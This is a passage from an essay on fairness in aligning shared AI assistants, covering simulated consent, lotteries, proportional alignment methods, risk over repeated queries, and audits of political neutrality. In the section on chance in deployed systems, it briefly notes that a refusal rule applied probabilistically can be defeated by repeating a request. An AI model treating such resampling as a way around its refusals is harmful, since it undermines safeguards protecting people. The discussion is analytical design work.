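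In one story, an AI research assistant needs a single number to complete a million-dollar grant proposal. The number is in a colleague's restricted file, which a settings mistake has left readable, and the colleague can't be reached. According to the researchers' answer key, the assistant should read the file. In the contrasting version, the file contains confidential genetic data and the number is for a footnote, so the assistant should not read it.

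Each model answered under four kinds of prompt. When told to follow rules, the models used few tokens (the units of text they generate) and were almost perfect on cases where the rule should stand, but did poorly where it should give way. When told to simulate a negotiation, they were nearly perfect on both kinds of case but used the most tokens. A prompt that let them choose between these methods gave results in between, with high accuracy and moderate token use. It seemed to help o4-mini, the smallest model, most. With a minimal prompt for a yes-or-no answer, the models used few tokens and were reasonably accurate, though less so when the rule should give way.

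The experiment shows that these models could change how they reasoned when told to, and often saved effort on easy cases. It is much weaker evidence for contractualism. The researchers set the correct answers by asking what would benefit everyone, and the bargaining prompt told the models to treat the outcome of the negotiation as the moral answer and to ignore prior assumptions about rights. High accuracy therefore mostly means the models followed the instructions. Adding up benefits and harms would probably have given the same answers, because the researchers paired large benefits with small harms and small benefits with large harms. To distinguish the Nash product from a sum, they would need cases where many people gain a little and one person loses a lot.

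### Whether a simulated agreement justifies anything

People who actually agree to an arrangement have taken part in the decision and could have refused. A simulated negotiation gives them neither opportunity. At best, it is evidence of what they would have accepted, and that evidence is only as good as the system's model of them. Systems often have the least data about minorities, so they may simulate minority users least accurately.

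In one story that Levine and colleagues used to develop their prompts, a stranger offers Hank a million dollars to replace one flower in his neighbour's flowerbed with a plastic one while the neighbour is away. The researchers count this as permissible because the neighbour would consent to a deal that benefits both of them. The neighbour presumably would consent in return for part of the money, but the story lets Hank spend it however he likes, so the neighbour may lose the flower and get nothing. A simulated agreement can't justify the damage unless Hank also gives the neighbour the share he would have agreed to.

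Levine and colleagues still want systems that simulate consultation to ask people for further input when circumstances change. They also suggest that AI debaters could represent different stakeholders while a human committee accepts or rejects the result. In their example of a late-night party, enforcing the usual noise limit would protect nobody because every neighbour has actually agreed to the noise. Simulation is easiest to defend when real consultation is impossible, the harm is small and reversible, and the people affected can object afterwards.

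Even an accurate simulation may be a poor justification if the fallback is bad. In the running example, a minority user whose only alternative is no assistant would accept policy A, because 1 point is better than none. With 153 majority users, maximizing the Nash product would select A, and the developer could truthfully tell her that she gains from it. But that doesn't answer her complaint, which is that under B she would have had five more points and no one else would have lost more than one.

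## Lotteries and policies in proportion to support

A developer who can't give all users the policy they want can give each a chance of getting it. Some philosophers think fairness to the losing side calls for such a chance. Researchers have also designed a training method that spreads a policy's outputs across groups in proportion to their size.

### Taurek's coin

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, denied that a rescuer who can save either one stranger or five others must save the five simply because there are more of them. Doggett (2014), in *What Would Taurek Do?*, sets out three arguments from Taurek's paper.

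Taurek thinks a rescuer who knows and likes David, the one person, may save him instead of the five. Liking David couldn't release anyone from a real duty to save the five, so he concludes that there was no such duty. He also argues that David may save himself if he can, and that a stranger may save him out of the same concern for his life. Finally, he denies that five deaths are worse than one, because the outcome that is worse for the five is better for David.

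The argument from David's own choice seems the weakest. People may favour themselves to some extent, as Voorhoeve's test of relevance assumes, but it isn't obvious that a stranger may also favour David. The argument from friendship has little bearing on a developer, who shouldn't have favourites among the users. The remaining argument is the denial that five deaths are worse than one. Like Suikkanen's remark about the World Cup viewers, it rests on the thought that nobody experiences the combined loss.

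If neither outcome is worse, the rescuer still has to choose. Taurek wrote that he would toss a coin, even between one person and fifty, and many philosophers have taken him to mean that everyone should. Doggett thinks this turns a remark about what Taurek would do into a moral rule. On Doggett's reading, the rescuer may save either group and goes wrong only by choosing for a bad reason, such as who is richest. Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, reads Taurek the same way. Lang and Lawlor (2016), in *Numbers Scepticism, Equal Chances and Pluralism*, also read Taurek as stopping short of requiring equal chances, but they think he should have accepted that both chances and numbers matter.

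The stricter reading would require the developer of the shared assistant to randomise, while Doggett's would let the developer pick a policy without a lottery, though not on the grounds that the majority users pay more. Neither reading settles the running example, because the people in these rescue cases all stand to lose the same thing, while a minority user has much more at stake than a majority user.

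### Giving larger groups larger chances

Kamm and Scanlon object that a coin toss, as in the case of the stranded swimmers, takes no account of anyone who joins one side. Muñoz replies that equality doesn't require each extra person to change the result. He separates anonymity, where swapping who wants what makes no difference, from responsiveness, where one person's change of mind can always break a tie. A unanimity rule is anonymous, since everyone has the same veto, but it isn't responsive. Taurek's principle works much like a unanimity rule, so it treats people as equals in the sense of being anonymous, and so does saving the larger group. Kamm and Scanlon's objection therefore needs responsiveness as a separate premise.

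A weighted lottery meets the objection by giving each group a chance in proportion to its size. One person has a one-third chance against two, and every newcomer changes the odds. Kamm has discussed such a procedure, and the philosopher Ben Saunders defends it as a way to respect both fairness and the good of saving more people. Jens Timmermann, another philosopher, reaches the same odds by drawing one person's name and then saving everyone in that person's group. He calls this an individualist lottery because the winner is a person rather than a group.

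Walden (2014), in *The Aid That Leaves Something to Chance*, points out that Timmermann's rescuer could instead draw the name of someone to abandon. People in the larger group would then have the smaller chance of rescue, even though every name would still be equally likely to be drawn. Something other than equal treatment of names must explain why larger groups should have a better chance. *Spinning the Wheel or Tossing a Coin?* (2011) also rejects the individualist lottery. It concludes that people who don't judge acts by their consequences should toss a coin if they have to randomise at all.

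Adams (2020) raises a different objection in *The Disrespectfulness of Weighted Survival Lotteries*. John sees one person on a rock and two on another, and runs a weighted lottery, which the lone person wins. He then spots a third person on the second rock and runs a new lottery, which the group of three wins. Finally, he notices one more person on each rock. The groups now number two and four, the same proportions as in the original lottery. Adams thinks that, on the most plausible reading of the weighted view, John should honour the original result and swim back to the first rock. Adding one person to each rock has then reversed his duty, which shouldn't happen if the two newcomers matter equally. Timmermann's version avoids this problem because it requires a new lottery whenever someone new appears.

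Walden's main argument is that a weighted lottery may be unnecessary because chance has already decided who is in the larger group. Suppose three castaways are on one island and two on another, and the rescuer knows nothing else about them. Each had a 60% chance of landing on the larger group's island, so saving the larger group already gives everyone a 60% chance of rescue. A weighted lottery would cut everyone's chance to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. This is a good argument when luck sorts people into groups. It works less well for the shared assistant, because the ten users who struggle with dense technical answers would lose every time.

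### A lottery or a compromise

The rescue cases have no middle option, since nobody can half-save everyone. The running example has policy B. Here is how it compares with two lotteries between A and C:

| Procedure | Expected utility of each majority user | Expected utility of each minority user | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin between A and C | 8 | 4 | 760 |
| Choose B | 8 | 6 | 780 |
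| Draw one user, who decides | 8.8 | 1.6 | 808 |
| Choose A with 80% probability and B with 20% | 8.8 | 2.0 | 812 |

The coin toss gives majority users the same expected utility as B, but gives each minority user 2 points less. Drawing one user at random, which social choice theorists call random dictatorship, leads to A 90% of the time and C 10% of the time. Mixing A and B gives the minority higher expected utility without lowering the majority's.

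The same holds for every lottery between A and C. Whatever the probability of C, some mixture that includes B gives majority users the same expected utility and minority users more. Muñoz points out that even Taurek forbids letting someone die when they could be saved without loss to anyone. A developer who tosses a coin between A and C when B is available makes a similar mistake, at least in terms of people's prospects.

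A lottery is sometimes better than a compromise. If B gave each minority user only 3 points, the coin toss would be better in expectation for them and no worse for the majority. So the developer has to check whether the middle option is better than the average of the extremes.

The two lotteries also differ on the outweighing test. A coin toss gives C the same chance however large the majority is, while under random dictatorship C's chance shrinks as the majority grows. With ninety million majority users and ten minority users, C's chance would be about one in nine million, which is hardly different from being outvoted.

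### How a trained policy can hold a lottery

A language model already chooses its outputs partly at random, so a developer can run a lottery by training it to give each kind of answer with the right probability. The usual RLHF objective, with its penalty for moving away from the starting model, even has a randomised policy as its exact solution:

policy(answer) ∝ starting model(answer) × e^(r(answer)/λ)

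Suppose the starting model gives two answers, X and Y, equally often, and 60% of pooled comparisons favour X. The fitted reward model scores X about 0.41 points higher than Y. If λ is 1, the trained policy gives X 60% of the time, in proportion to its support, but if λ is 0.1, it gives X 98% of the time. Developers set λ to keep the policy near the starting model, so any match with people's support is a coincidence. A system that always outputs its most probable words also removes the lottery, whatever probabilities it learned.

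Nash learning from human feedback randomises for a different reason. It treats training as a game between two policies, in which each tries to produce the answer that people prefer:

choose π₁ to maximise the minimum, over all π₂, of P(an answer from π₁ beats an answer from π₂)

The solution is known in voting theory as a maximal lottery, a rule that Peter Fishburn studied in 1984. If three options form an evenly balanced cycle, each gets a third of the probability. But if a majority prefers one option to every other, that option gets all of it, because a rival policy that always picked that option would beat any policy that sometimes picked another. In the running example, A beats both B and C by 90 to 10, so Nash learning always picks A, as it would if the majority had 51 users and the minority 49.

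A maximal lottery randomises only to resolve cycles and ties. Nash learning has a better worst-case guarantee on average utility than RLHF, but it gives a minority no share of the outputs when a majority has a clear favourite.

### Population-proportional alignment

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, designed a method that gives every group some share. A group here means everyone who ranks the same option first. They ask for four properties:

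- **Monotonicity.** Moving an option up in someone's ranking never lowers its probability.
- **Pareto efficiency.** If everyone prefers one option to another, the preferred option gets at least as much probability.
- **Population-proportional alignment.** An option's probability, divided by the share of people who rank it first, never falls below some positive number α, which can depend on the population. At α = 1 the policy is exactly proportional.
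- **Population-bounded manipulability.** A group with share w that misreports its preferences can raise its favourite's probability to at most γ₁w + γ₂, where γ₁ is positive and the two constants add up to 1.

RLHF and Nash learning both fail the last two. In one example, three groups with different favourites make up about 42%, 25% and 33% of the population, and each group's members are evenly split between the other two options. If everyone answers honestly, Nash learning gives the largest group's favourite all the probability. If the 33% group pretends to prefer the 25% group's favourite to the largest group's, the majority preferences form a cycle, and the probability of the 33% group's own favourite rises from zero to 50%.

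Random dictatorship has all four properties, but no method can implement it from pooled comparisons, because they don't show how many people rank each option first. In the running example, suppose for now that everyone always picks the option they prefer. Ninety people rank the policies A, B, C and ten rank them C, B, A. The pooled comparisons would be the same if eighty people ranked them A, B, C, ten A, C, B and ten B, C, A, even though nobody would then rank C first.

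The data do set an upper limit on each group's share. Everyone who ranks an option first picks it in every comparison, so the group can't be larger than the option's lowest share of the vote against any rival:

uᵢ = the minimum, over all other options j, of P(i beats j)

Kim and colleagues then give each option a probability in proportion to its limit:

π(i) = uᵢ / (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_M)

In the running example, the limits are 0.9 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.1 for C. Dividing each by their sum, 1.1, gives A a probability of 82% and the others 9% each. B gets a share even though nobody ranks it first, because the data can't rule out a group that does. Each option gets at least 91% of its proportional share. The developer can calculate this guarantee from the comparisons alone. When only two options are serious contenders, each option's probability equals its proportional share.

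This policy gives majority users an expected 8.73 points and minority users 2.0. It is also slightly wasteful, because a mix of 80% A and 20% B would give the majority 8.8 and the minority the same 2.0. The definition of proportionality uses only first choices, so it doesn't account for both groups finding B nearly as good as their favourite. Kim and colleagues leave lower-ranked preferences to future work.

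The upper limits also depend on people choosing consistently. If users choose by the Bradley-Terry model, majority users often pick B over A by mistake, because the two differ by only one point. A then wins 66% of comparisons with B, so its estimated upper limit is 66% even though 90% of users are best off with it. The method would give A 55%, B 28% and C 17%. These mistakes happen to help the minority here, but they would help any unpopular option that people sometimes pick by mistake.

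Proportionality also conflicts with majority rule. Kim and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee every group a share and always choose an option that a majority prefers to every other. They let the developer choose a point in between:

π(i) ∝ uᵢ × e^(βuᵢ)

Here β controls how strongly the method favours popular options, and is unrelated to the β in distortion bounds. Setting β = 0 gives the original method. In the running example, with consistent choices, A's probability rises to 91% at β = 1 and above 99% at β = 5.

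### What the experiments found

Kim and colleagues first tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on invented preferences among ten colours and on 52,000 general prompts. For the general prompts, GPT-4.1 simulated comparisons by groups that differed in expertise or preferred style. The win rate is the share of comparisons won against a randomly chosen film or the original language model.

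| Test | Method | Win rate | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| Films | Nash learning | 77.1% | 0 |
| Films | Proportional, β = 0 | 59.9% | 0.49 |
| Colours | Direct preference optimisation | 85.7% | 0.00 |
| Colours | Proportional, β = 0 | 61.6% | 0.09 |
| Expertise | Direct preference optimisation | 77.0% | 0.13 |
| Expertise | Proportional, β = 0 | 76.1% | 0.14 |
| Style | Direct preference optimisation | 84.8% | 0.38 |
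| Style | Proportional, β = 0 | 84.0% | 0.50 |

With films, the method gave every group at least about half its proportional share, but its win rate was much lower. The method was also much harder to manipulate. On average, a group that misreported its preferences raised its favourite's probability by 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning, and less than 0.1 under the new method at β = 1.

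The results for language models are weaker. An α of 0.09 means at least one colour got less than a tenth of its proportional share. On the general prompts, direct preference optimisation left at least one group with about 13% of its proportional share in the expertise test and 38% in the style test. The new method raised these figures to 14% and 50%, so only the style test shows a clear improvement. Using GPT-4.1 to classify the trained model's answers by group adds noise. Kim and colleagues call these results initial evidence that the method can scale, and say that measuring proportionality in language models remains an open problem.

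### Chance in a deployed system

A developer can draw once for each answer or once for the whole policy. If A has a 90% chance and C a 10% chance, drawing per answer makes about one answer in ten plain, while a single draw gives the minority users plain answers either always or never. Their expected utility is the same either way, but after a single draw most of them would probably feel that they had lost. A single draw also goes out of date as people join or leave, which raises Adams's problem of when to draw again.

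If the system holds a new lottery for each answer, users who can ask privately may repeat a request until they get an answer they like. This is harmless for writing style, but it defeats a refusal rule. If the system complies with a request 10% of the time, someone who asks 22 times has a 90% chance of success.

Users also need a reason to believe the draw was fair. Spiekermann (2021), in *Good reasons for losers*, argues that equal chances aren't enough to justify a result to those who lose, and that they are also owed a true statement that it could easily have gone the other way. A developer who gave C a one-in-nine-million chance couldn't honestly tell the minority users this, and even one in ten seems doubtful.

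With a separate draw for each answer, users could roughly check the odds by keeping count. If plain answers really had a 10% chance, 29 dense answers in a row would occur less than 5% of the time. Nobody can check a single draw this way, because it gives only one result. The developer could publish the rule beforehand and tie the result to something nobody controls, such as the winning numbers in a public lottery. Users would still have to trust that the developer trained the policy that won.

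Randomising is a bad idea when one of the options would seriously harm someone. Jones, trapped in the transmitter room, could hardly accept that it was fair to toss a coin between rescuing him and letting the viewers watch their football match. A lottery suits people whose claims are about equally strong, which is also where Diamond's objection to Harsanyi is most persuasive.

Proportional methods guarantee some probability to whatever any group ranks first, even if it is harmful. Suppose one evaluator in a thousand most wants the assistant to give instructions for making a poison. An exactly proportional policy would do so in about one answer in a thousand. The developer therefore has to remove such options before holding any lottery. The developer can't use proportional support to choose which options to remove, since every option with a group behind it would keep its share. That choice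 needs a separate standard of harm, which the developer has to justify to the people whose first choice it rules out.

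## Risk, and decisions repeated over many queries

Even a developer who never holds a lottery exposes users to chance, because a trained policy will answer queries that nobody has asked yet. We can judge the policy ex ante, by each person's prospects before anyone knows who will lose, or ex post, by what each person ends up with.

### A fixed and a rotating minority

In the running example so far, the same ten users have struggled with every dense answer, so under policy A their prospects and their results are both 1 point per answer.

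Suppose instead that the difficulty depends on the subject. Chemists struggle with dense answers about law, lawyers struggle with dense answers about chemistry, and each user ends up in the minority position on a random tenth of queries. On any one query, ninety users still get 9 points from A and ten still get 1. But each user's expected utility under A is now

0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2

| Policy | Largest complaint, fixed minority | Expected utility of every user, rotating minority | Largest complaint, rotating minority |
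|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 8.2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 7.8 | 0.4 |
| C | 2 | 7.0 | 1.2 |

When the minority rotates, everyone expects to do best under A. The complaint rule switches from B to A, and maximin switches from C to A. The sum selects A in both cases, because the total is 820 per query whoever the ten users are. When everyone has the same chance of being in each position, each person's expected utility equals the average utility, so a rule based on each person's expected utility will agree with the sum.

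Repetition also brings each user's average result closer to her expected result. A user does better under A than under B if she is in the minority position on fewer than a sixth of her queries. After 20 queries, about 13% of users will have done worse under A. After 100 queries the figure is about 2%, and after 1,000 each user's chance of having done worse is less than one in a billion. Over many queries, the gains from A therefore go to the same people who bear the losses. Repetition doesn't help someone who asks one question, gets an answer she can't follow and never returns.

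### A dilemma for contractualism

Philosophers have discussed the choice between judging prospects and judging results mostly in connection with risks to life. Fried (2011) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?* that contractualists rule out too little if they judge prospects and too much if they judge results.

Fried reads Scanlon's 1998 book as judging principles by their results. She cites the philosopher Elizabeth Ashford, who suggested in 2003 that any other reading would make Scanlon abandon his commitment to considering how principles actually affect particular people. But almost every useful activity eventually does someone serious harm. If someone who will die building a bridge could foresee her death, her objection to the bridge would be stronger than any commuter's objection to heavy traffic. The same reasoning would block vaccines and most other projects, a result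 that the philosopher John Broome called moral gridlock.

Judging principles by people's prospects avoids gridlock, because most people accept small risks in return for wider benefits. But the principles that give a typical person the best prospects are roughly those that maximise total well-being, so contractualists end up with much the same answer as utilitarians. Fried allows for exceptions where some people face a greater risk than others from the start, though she thinks these are unusual in cases of bodily harm. Such exceptions may be common among users of an assistant, since someone who struggles with technical writing today will probably struggle with it tomorrow.

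James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, describes a similar dilemma. If actual outcomes count, contractualists can hardly justify the risks of most public policy, but if only expected outcomes count, it is unclear how their advice differs from cost-benefit analysis. James favours judging prospects.

Some contractualists try to avoid the dilemma by treating harm that is certain differently from a risk of harm. Scanlon would interrupt the World Cup to free Jones, but he would let a company build new transmission towers even if some workers were likely to suffer injuries as bad as his, provided the builders took adequate precautions. Fried thinks this distinction must depend on whether the harm is certain, and she doubts that certainty can justify it. Outside philosophers' examples, no harm is completely certain beforehand, since even a loaded gun can misfire.

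### Frick's case for prospects

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and Social Risk*, developed a version of contractualism that compares people's prospects. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out Frick's main example before criticising his view. A virus will kill a million children unless doctors choose one of these vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
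- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying.
- Vaccine 3 leaves 999,000 children unharmed but cannot save 1,000 others, whom doctors have already identified by their genes.

Suppose full health is worth 10 points, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. Each child's expected utility is then 8 under Vaccine 1 and 9.99 under Vaccine 2. A doctor with one patient, who cared only about that child's interests, would choose Vaccine 2. The other 999,999 children don't change that child's prospects, so the same reasoning applies to each of them. Whatever happens, the doctor can tell every family that Vaccine 2 was the best choice for their child, given what anyone knew.

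A rule that compares results would choose Vaccine 1, because Vaccine 2 is almost certain to kill at least one child and death is worse than a paralysed leg. That choice would leave a million children disabled to prevent about a thousand deaths, even though every child has better prospects under Vaccine 2. This is a strong argument for judging prospects rather than results.

Frick doesn't permit every policy with a good average. He would choose Vaccine 1 over Vaccine 3 because the 1,000 identified children have nothing to gain from Vaccine 3 and everything to lose. The fixed minority is in a similar position, with much lower stakes, while the rotating minority is more like the children who receive Vaccine 2. So on Frick's approach, the developer should choose B for the fixed minority and A for the rotating one.

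Comparing prospects one person at a time can also ignore how many people are affected, even when that seems to matter. Suppose rescuers can save a trapped miner, or spend the same money on reducing a hundred other miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. The safety work would save two lives on average, but Frick would rescue the trapped miner, whose death is otherwise certain. With a thousand other miners, the safety work would save twenty on average. Frick concedes that his theory goes too far when the expected deaths are numerous enough, and he lets other moral considerations, such as the greater loss of life, override it. Rüger replies that someone who judges results could invoke the same considerations to avoid paralysing a million children. Frick's example therefore favours his theory less than it first seems to.

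### When someone will certainly lose

In Rüger's example, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. He will shoot either at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the 25 reinforced boxes. The reinforced glass would stop the bullets, but its fragments would disfigure the people inside and reduce each one's utility from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, then under contractualism, you should save her.

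If the boxes are opaque, nobody knows who is in the ordinary one, and each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being there. Each hostage's expected utility is about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Judging by these prospects, you should let him kill one person to spare 25 others a much smaller harm. Rüger sees no reason why not knowing who is in which box should make this acceptable.

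The answer also depends on the number of hostages, because killing the one person improves everyone's prospects only if there are more than twenty reinforced boxes. A plain sum has the same threshold, because one loss of 10 points equals twenty losses of half a point.

Frick describes his approach as counting the numbers without aggregating, because a larger group improves each person's odds. Rüger admits that his objection partly assumes what it is meant to show, since someone who thinks prospects are what matter will accept the result. But the example shows that when everyone is equally ignorant, judging by prospects protects the loser no better than summing does.

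Anonymous data can leave a developer with the same kind of ignorance. Suppose the same ten users always struggle, but the records don't show who they are. As far as the developer knows, each user has a one in ten chance of being among them, so everyone's expected utility under A is 8.2. It would also be 8.2 if the minority rotated, but here the same ten people will get 1 point every time.

One answer is to calculate prospects from what users know about themselves. Users who can barely follow technical answers generally know it, so for them the expected utility of A is 1. This works less well when people don't know what they are missing, as with the students whose assistant never mentions the Pell Grant.

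Frick would permit a vaccine that was bound to fail some children if identifying them required a very expensive test, because there are limits to what doctors must spend on information. A developer has a weaker excuse for not knowing whom a policy harms if it could group comparisons by user cheaply while protecting people's privacy. If that ignorance excused developers just as well, they could make a policy easier to justify by choosing not to find out whom it harms.

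### Averages and minimums in a reward

The order in which a developer averages rewards and takes the minimum can determine which policy wins. Let rᵢ be user i's reward for an answer to a prompt. One objective is

the minimum, over all users i, of [the average of rᵢ over prompts]

This is an ex ante measure, because each user's average reward is what they can expect from a randomly chosen prompt. MaxMin-RLHF uses a version of it for groups. An objective that is closer to an ex post judgement is

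the average, over prompts, of [the minimum of rᵢ over all users i]

| Policy | Either objective, fixed minority | Minimum of averages, rotating minority | Average of minimums, rotating minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 8.2 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 7.8 | 6 |
| C | 7 | 7.0 | 7 |

For any policy, the minimum of the averages is at least as high as the average of the minimums. A large gap means the losses fall on different users on different prompts. If there is no gap, the same user can be worst off on every prompt, as in the fixed minority.

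Taking a minimum for each prompt treats every answer as the only one a person will ever receive. When the minority rotates, this method rejects A because of small losses that the same people soon make up. A better ex post measure would compare the lowest total any user received over a longer period. After 1,000 queries, the unluckiest of the hundred users would average about 8.0 points per answer under A and 7.8 under B, so this measure would probably also choose A.

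Taking a minimum for each prompt also does little for a private assistant, where most answers affect only the person who asked. The minimum is then that person's reward, so averaging over prompts gives the average reward, with each person weighted by how much they use the assistant. To protect users whom the assistant serves badly, the developer has to calculate each user's average first and then compare users.

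An average over all users' answers can still hide a recurring loss to some users, however many queries the developer tests. Suppose ten users are in the minority position on half of all queries, and each of the other ninety on one query in eighteen. The overall average under A is still 8.2, but the ten users average only 5 points, compared with 7 under B. The other ninety average 8.6 under A and 7.9 under B. If the developer applies the complaint rule to each user's average, it selects B, because the ten users' loss of 2 points under A is larger than anyone's loss under B.

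### Answers, policies and model versions

A risk can also seem more or less serious depending on whether a developer judges a single case or all cases together. Fried imagines a flu vaccine that kills one person in a million. The risk to each person who receives it is tiny, but if ten million people receive it, about ten will die. She objects to treating these as different actions with different risks, since both describe the same vaccination programme.

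Suppose an assistant makes a dangerous mistake in one answer in a million. The risk looks negligible for a single answer, but a developer releasing a model version that will give ten million answers should expect about ten such mistakes. The benefits multiply too, so scale alone doesn't make the risk unjustified. But it can change which precautions are reasonable, because a safeguard that would be far too expensive for one answer may be affordable when the developer spreads its cost over ten million.

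At this scale, a rule that looks only at the largest actual complaint is of little use for choosing between versions. If another version makes the same mistake in one answer in 10,000, it will produce about a thousand victims instead of ten. Somebody will almost certainly suffer the worst outcome under either version, so the largest complaint is the same. The rule can favour the much safer version only if it breaks ties by counting victims.

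Developers also learn more with each version. Fried discusses two cases from Kamm that suggest why this might matter. Kamm would let a town use a speeding ambulance if it saved five patients for every pedestrian it killed, since that improves everyone's chance of survival. But she would not let the town agree in advance that the driver must never brake for a pedestrian if five patients would die as a result. When the ambulance is about to hit someone, the arrangement is clearly no longer in that person's interest.

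Frick similarly requires each step of a procedure to be justifiable when someone takes it. The first release of A might pass this test if the developer could not have known who would struggle. If the records later showed that the same ten users always struggled, releasing another version of A would need a new justification, and those users could object to the release.

Fried finds such reversals arbitrary. A person who agreed to a rule beforehand is still the same person after learning that she will lose, so anyone who defends the reversal has to explain why her later preference should count instead of her earlier one. Rüger also doubts that learning the victims' names always matters. Suppose two vaccines would each fail a different group of a thousand children. If doctors choose one at random and then learn whom it will fail, he thinks they have no reason to switch. Similarly, the developer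 would gain nothing by replacing A with a policy that left ten other users at 1 point. B is different because it leaves nobody below 6, but someone who judges policies by their results could have recommended it from the start.

Averaging also fails to compensate people for a single grave loss, even if everyone faces the same risk. Suppose policy E gives each user 9 points per answer, except that one answer in 100,000 harms the user badly enough to count as −10,000. Its expected utility is about 8.9, so everyone in the rotating example prefers it to A beforehand. But a user who suffered the harm would need more than 12,000 further answers to catch up with what she could have expected from A, and if the harm killed her, she could never catch up.

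Someone who judges prospects could still defend E, since people accept small risks of death for ordinary conveniences. But the same person would have trouble explaining what the developer owed the victim afterwards. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why victims of a justified risk should receive compensation. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they face, which would give the victim an objection of her own.

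Walen (2020), in *Risks and weak aggregation*, argues that no single way of judging risk suits every case. He would judge a decision by people's prospects when their claims align at the time it is made, but not when their claims conflict. That supports using each user's average reward when losses are small and rotate among users. But for the fixed minority, the developer has to compare what different people stand to lose. Even when everyone's prospects align, a separate limit on the chance of grave harm would be sensible, because enough slightly better answers could otherwise offset any such harm in the average.

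## What is lost when equal standing is ignored, and what it costs to keep

A user who is outvoted on query after query loses welfare if another policy would have served her better. She may also lose a justification if the developer cannot give her a reason that takes her own stake into account. And the data may no longer show that she disagreed.

These losses can occur separately. In the running example, choosing A over B leaves each of the ten minority users 5 points worse off. Suppose the developer picks B, but only because an executive likes its tone. The minority users then get their 6 points but no justification, and a new executive could reverse the choice. The record of what users preferred can also be lost under a good policy. A reward model that ranks B first stores a score for B but doesn't record that ten people preferred C, so a developer who wanted to reconsider would have to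 ask everyone again.

Direct evidence of lost welfare comes mostly from simulations, such as the MaxMin-RLHF tests in which pooled training served the smaller group badly. Audits with real people measure whether they approve of a model's answers or find their own views in them, which is slightly different from welfare.

### Whose views the models reflect

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) summarises the earlier audits, which found that models tended to align with Western values. A 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues found that the opinions of OpenAI's instruction-tuned models were closest to those of the demographic groups that had supplied the annotations. Human answers also varied more than the models' answers.

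A much larger audit covers recent models. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked 7,434 Americans to rate answers to questions about 20 divisive policy issues, including abortion and gun control. They adapted most of the questions from Reddit posts. Participants stated their own position on an issue, then rated one answer without knowing which model had written it. Some answers were the models' defaults. GPT 5.4 also wrote answers from each side's perspective and balanced answers with a paragraph for each side. Approval runs from 0 to 1:

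| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT 5.4, conservative perspective | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT 5.4, liberal perspective | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT 5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

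Liberals liked four of the five defaults more than conservatives did, though the lean varied by issue, and on school vouchers conservatives liked most of the defaults more. The researchers chose issues on which Americans are closely divided, so this doesn't show a small minority being outvoted. It also doesn't show that pooled training caused the lean.

Stray and colleagues also propose a rule for choosing answers. It discards any answer if another would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's, then picks the remaining answer for which the two sides' approval is most nearly equal. If both sides approve of a remaining answer equally, the rule picks the same answer as maximin applied to the two sides' averages. Balanced answers won under this rule on 60% of the issues.

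When the two sides are equally large, a sum also selects the balanced answer, since its average approval is about 0.69, compared with 0.61 for either one-sided answer. The rules select different answers when one side is much larger. Replacing the liberal answer with the balanced one lowers each liberal's approval by 0.06 and raises each conservative's by 0.21. If approval measured utility, the liberal answer would therefore have the higher sum once liberals made up more than about 78% of users. With ninety liberals and ten conservatives, a sum would select the liberal answer, although each conservative would lose more than three times what each liberal gained relative to the balanced answer.

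Balanced answers lowered approval much more on some issues than on others. On abortion, they lowered approval among conservatives by 26%, compared with less than 10% on average for either side. But participants gave very low ratings to 4% of the balanced answers they read, compared with 7% of the default answers and 14% of the one-sided answers.

### The record that people disagreed

An answer can please both sides on average and still leave out most of what people think. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures how many distinct viewpoints a model's answer represents. Each of 1,208 Americans received three of 60 questions, wrote down their own view, rated how well answers from eight models represented it, and voted on other participants' statements. The study used these votes to group people with similar opinions, and counted a viewpoint as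 covered if its group gave the answer an average rating of at least 4 out of 5.

The eight models covered 39% of the viewpoints on average. Choosing the best model for each viewpoint would have raised this to only 69%. The measure gives every viewpoint equal weight, however few people hold it. In an illustration about gun control, covering two of six viewpoints scores 33%, even though about two-thirds of participants hold one of those two.

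Majorities also went unrepresented. When the researchers weighted viewpoints by how many people held them, the models averaged 48%, and seven of the eight scored lower than a hypothetical model that covered only the most common view on each question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that large groups may be harder to satisfy because people who share a view can still disagree about whether an answer represents it.

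The models that covered more viewpoints also tended to look more politically slanted in a separate study. The comparison included only seven models, so this is weak evidence, but a plausible explanation is that a bland, centrist answer can look neutral because it leaves out everyone's actual position.

Disagreement can also disappear before anyone fits a reward model. For the Meta-led project *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each everyday request, such as help with writing or travel plans, participants chose among four answers, three of which the researchers had picked to reflect different values. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models and scored the participants' choices and the models' answers on two scales, one from traditional to secular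 values and the other from security to self-expression.

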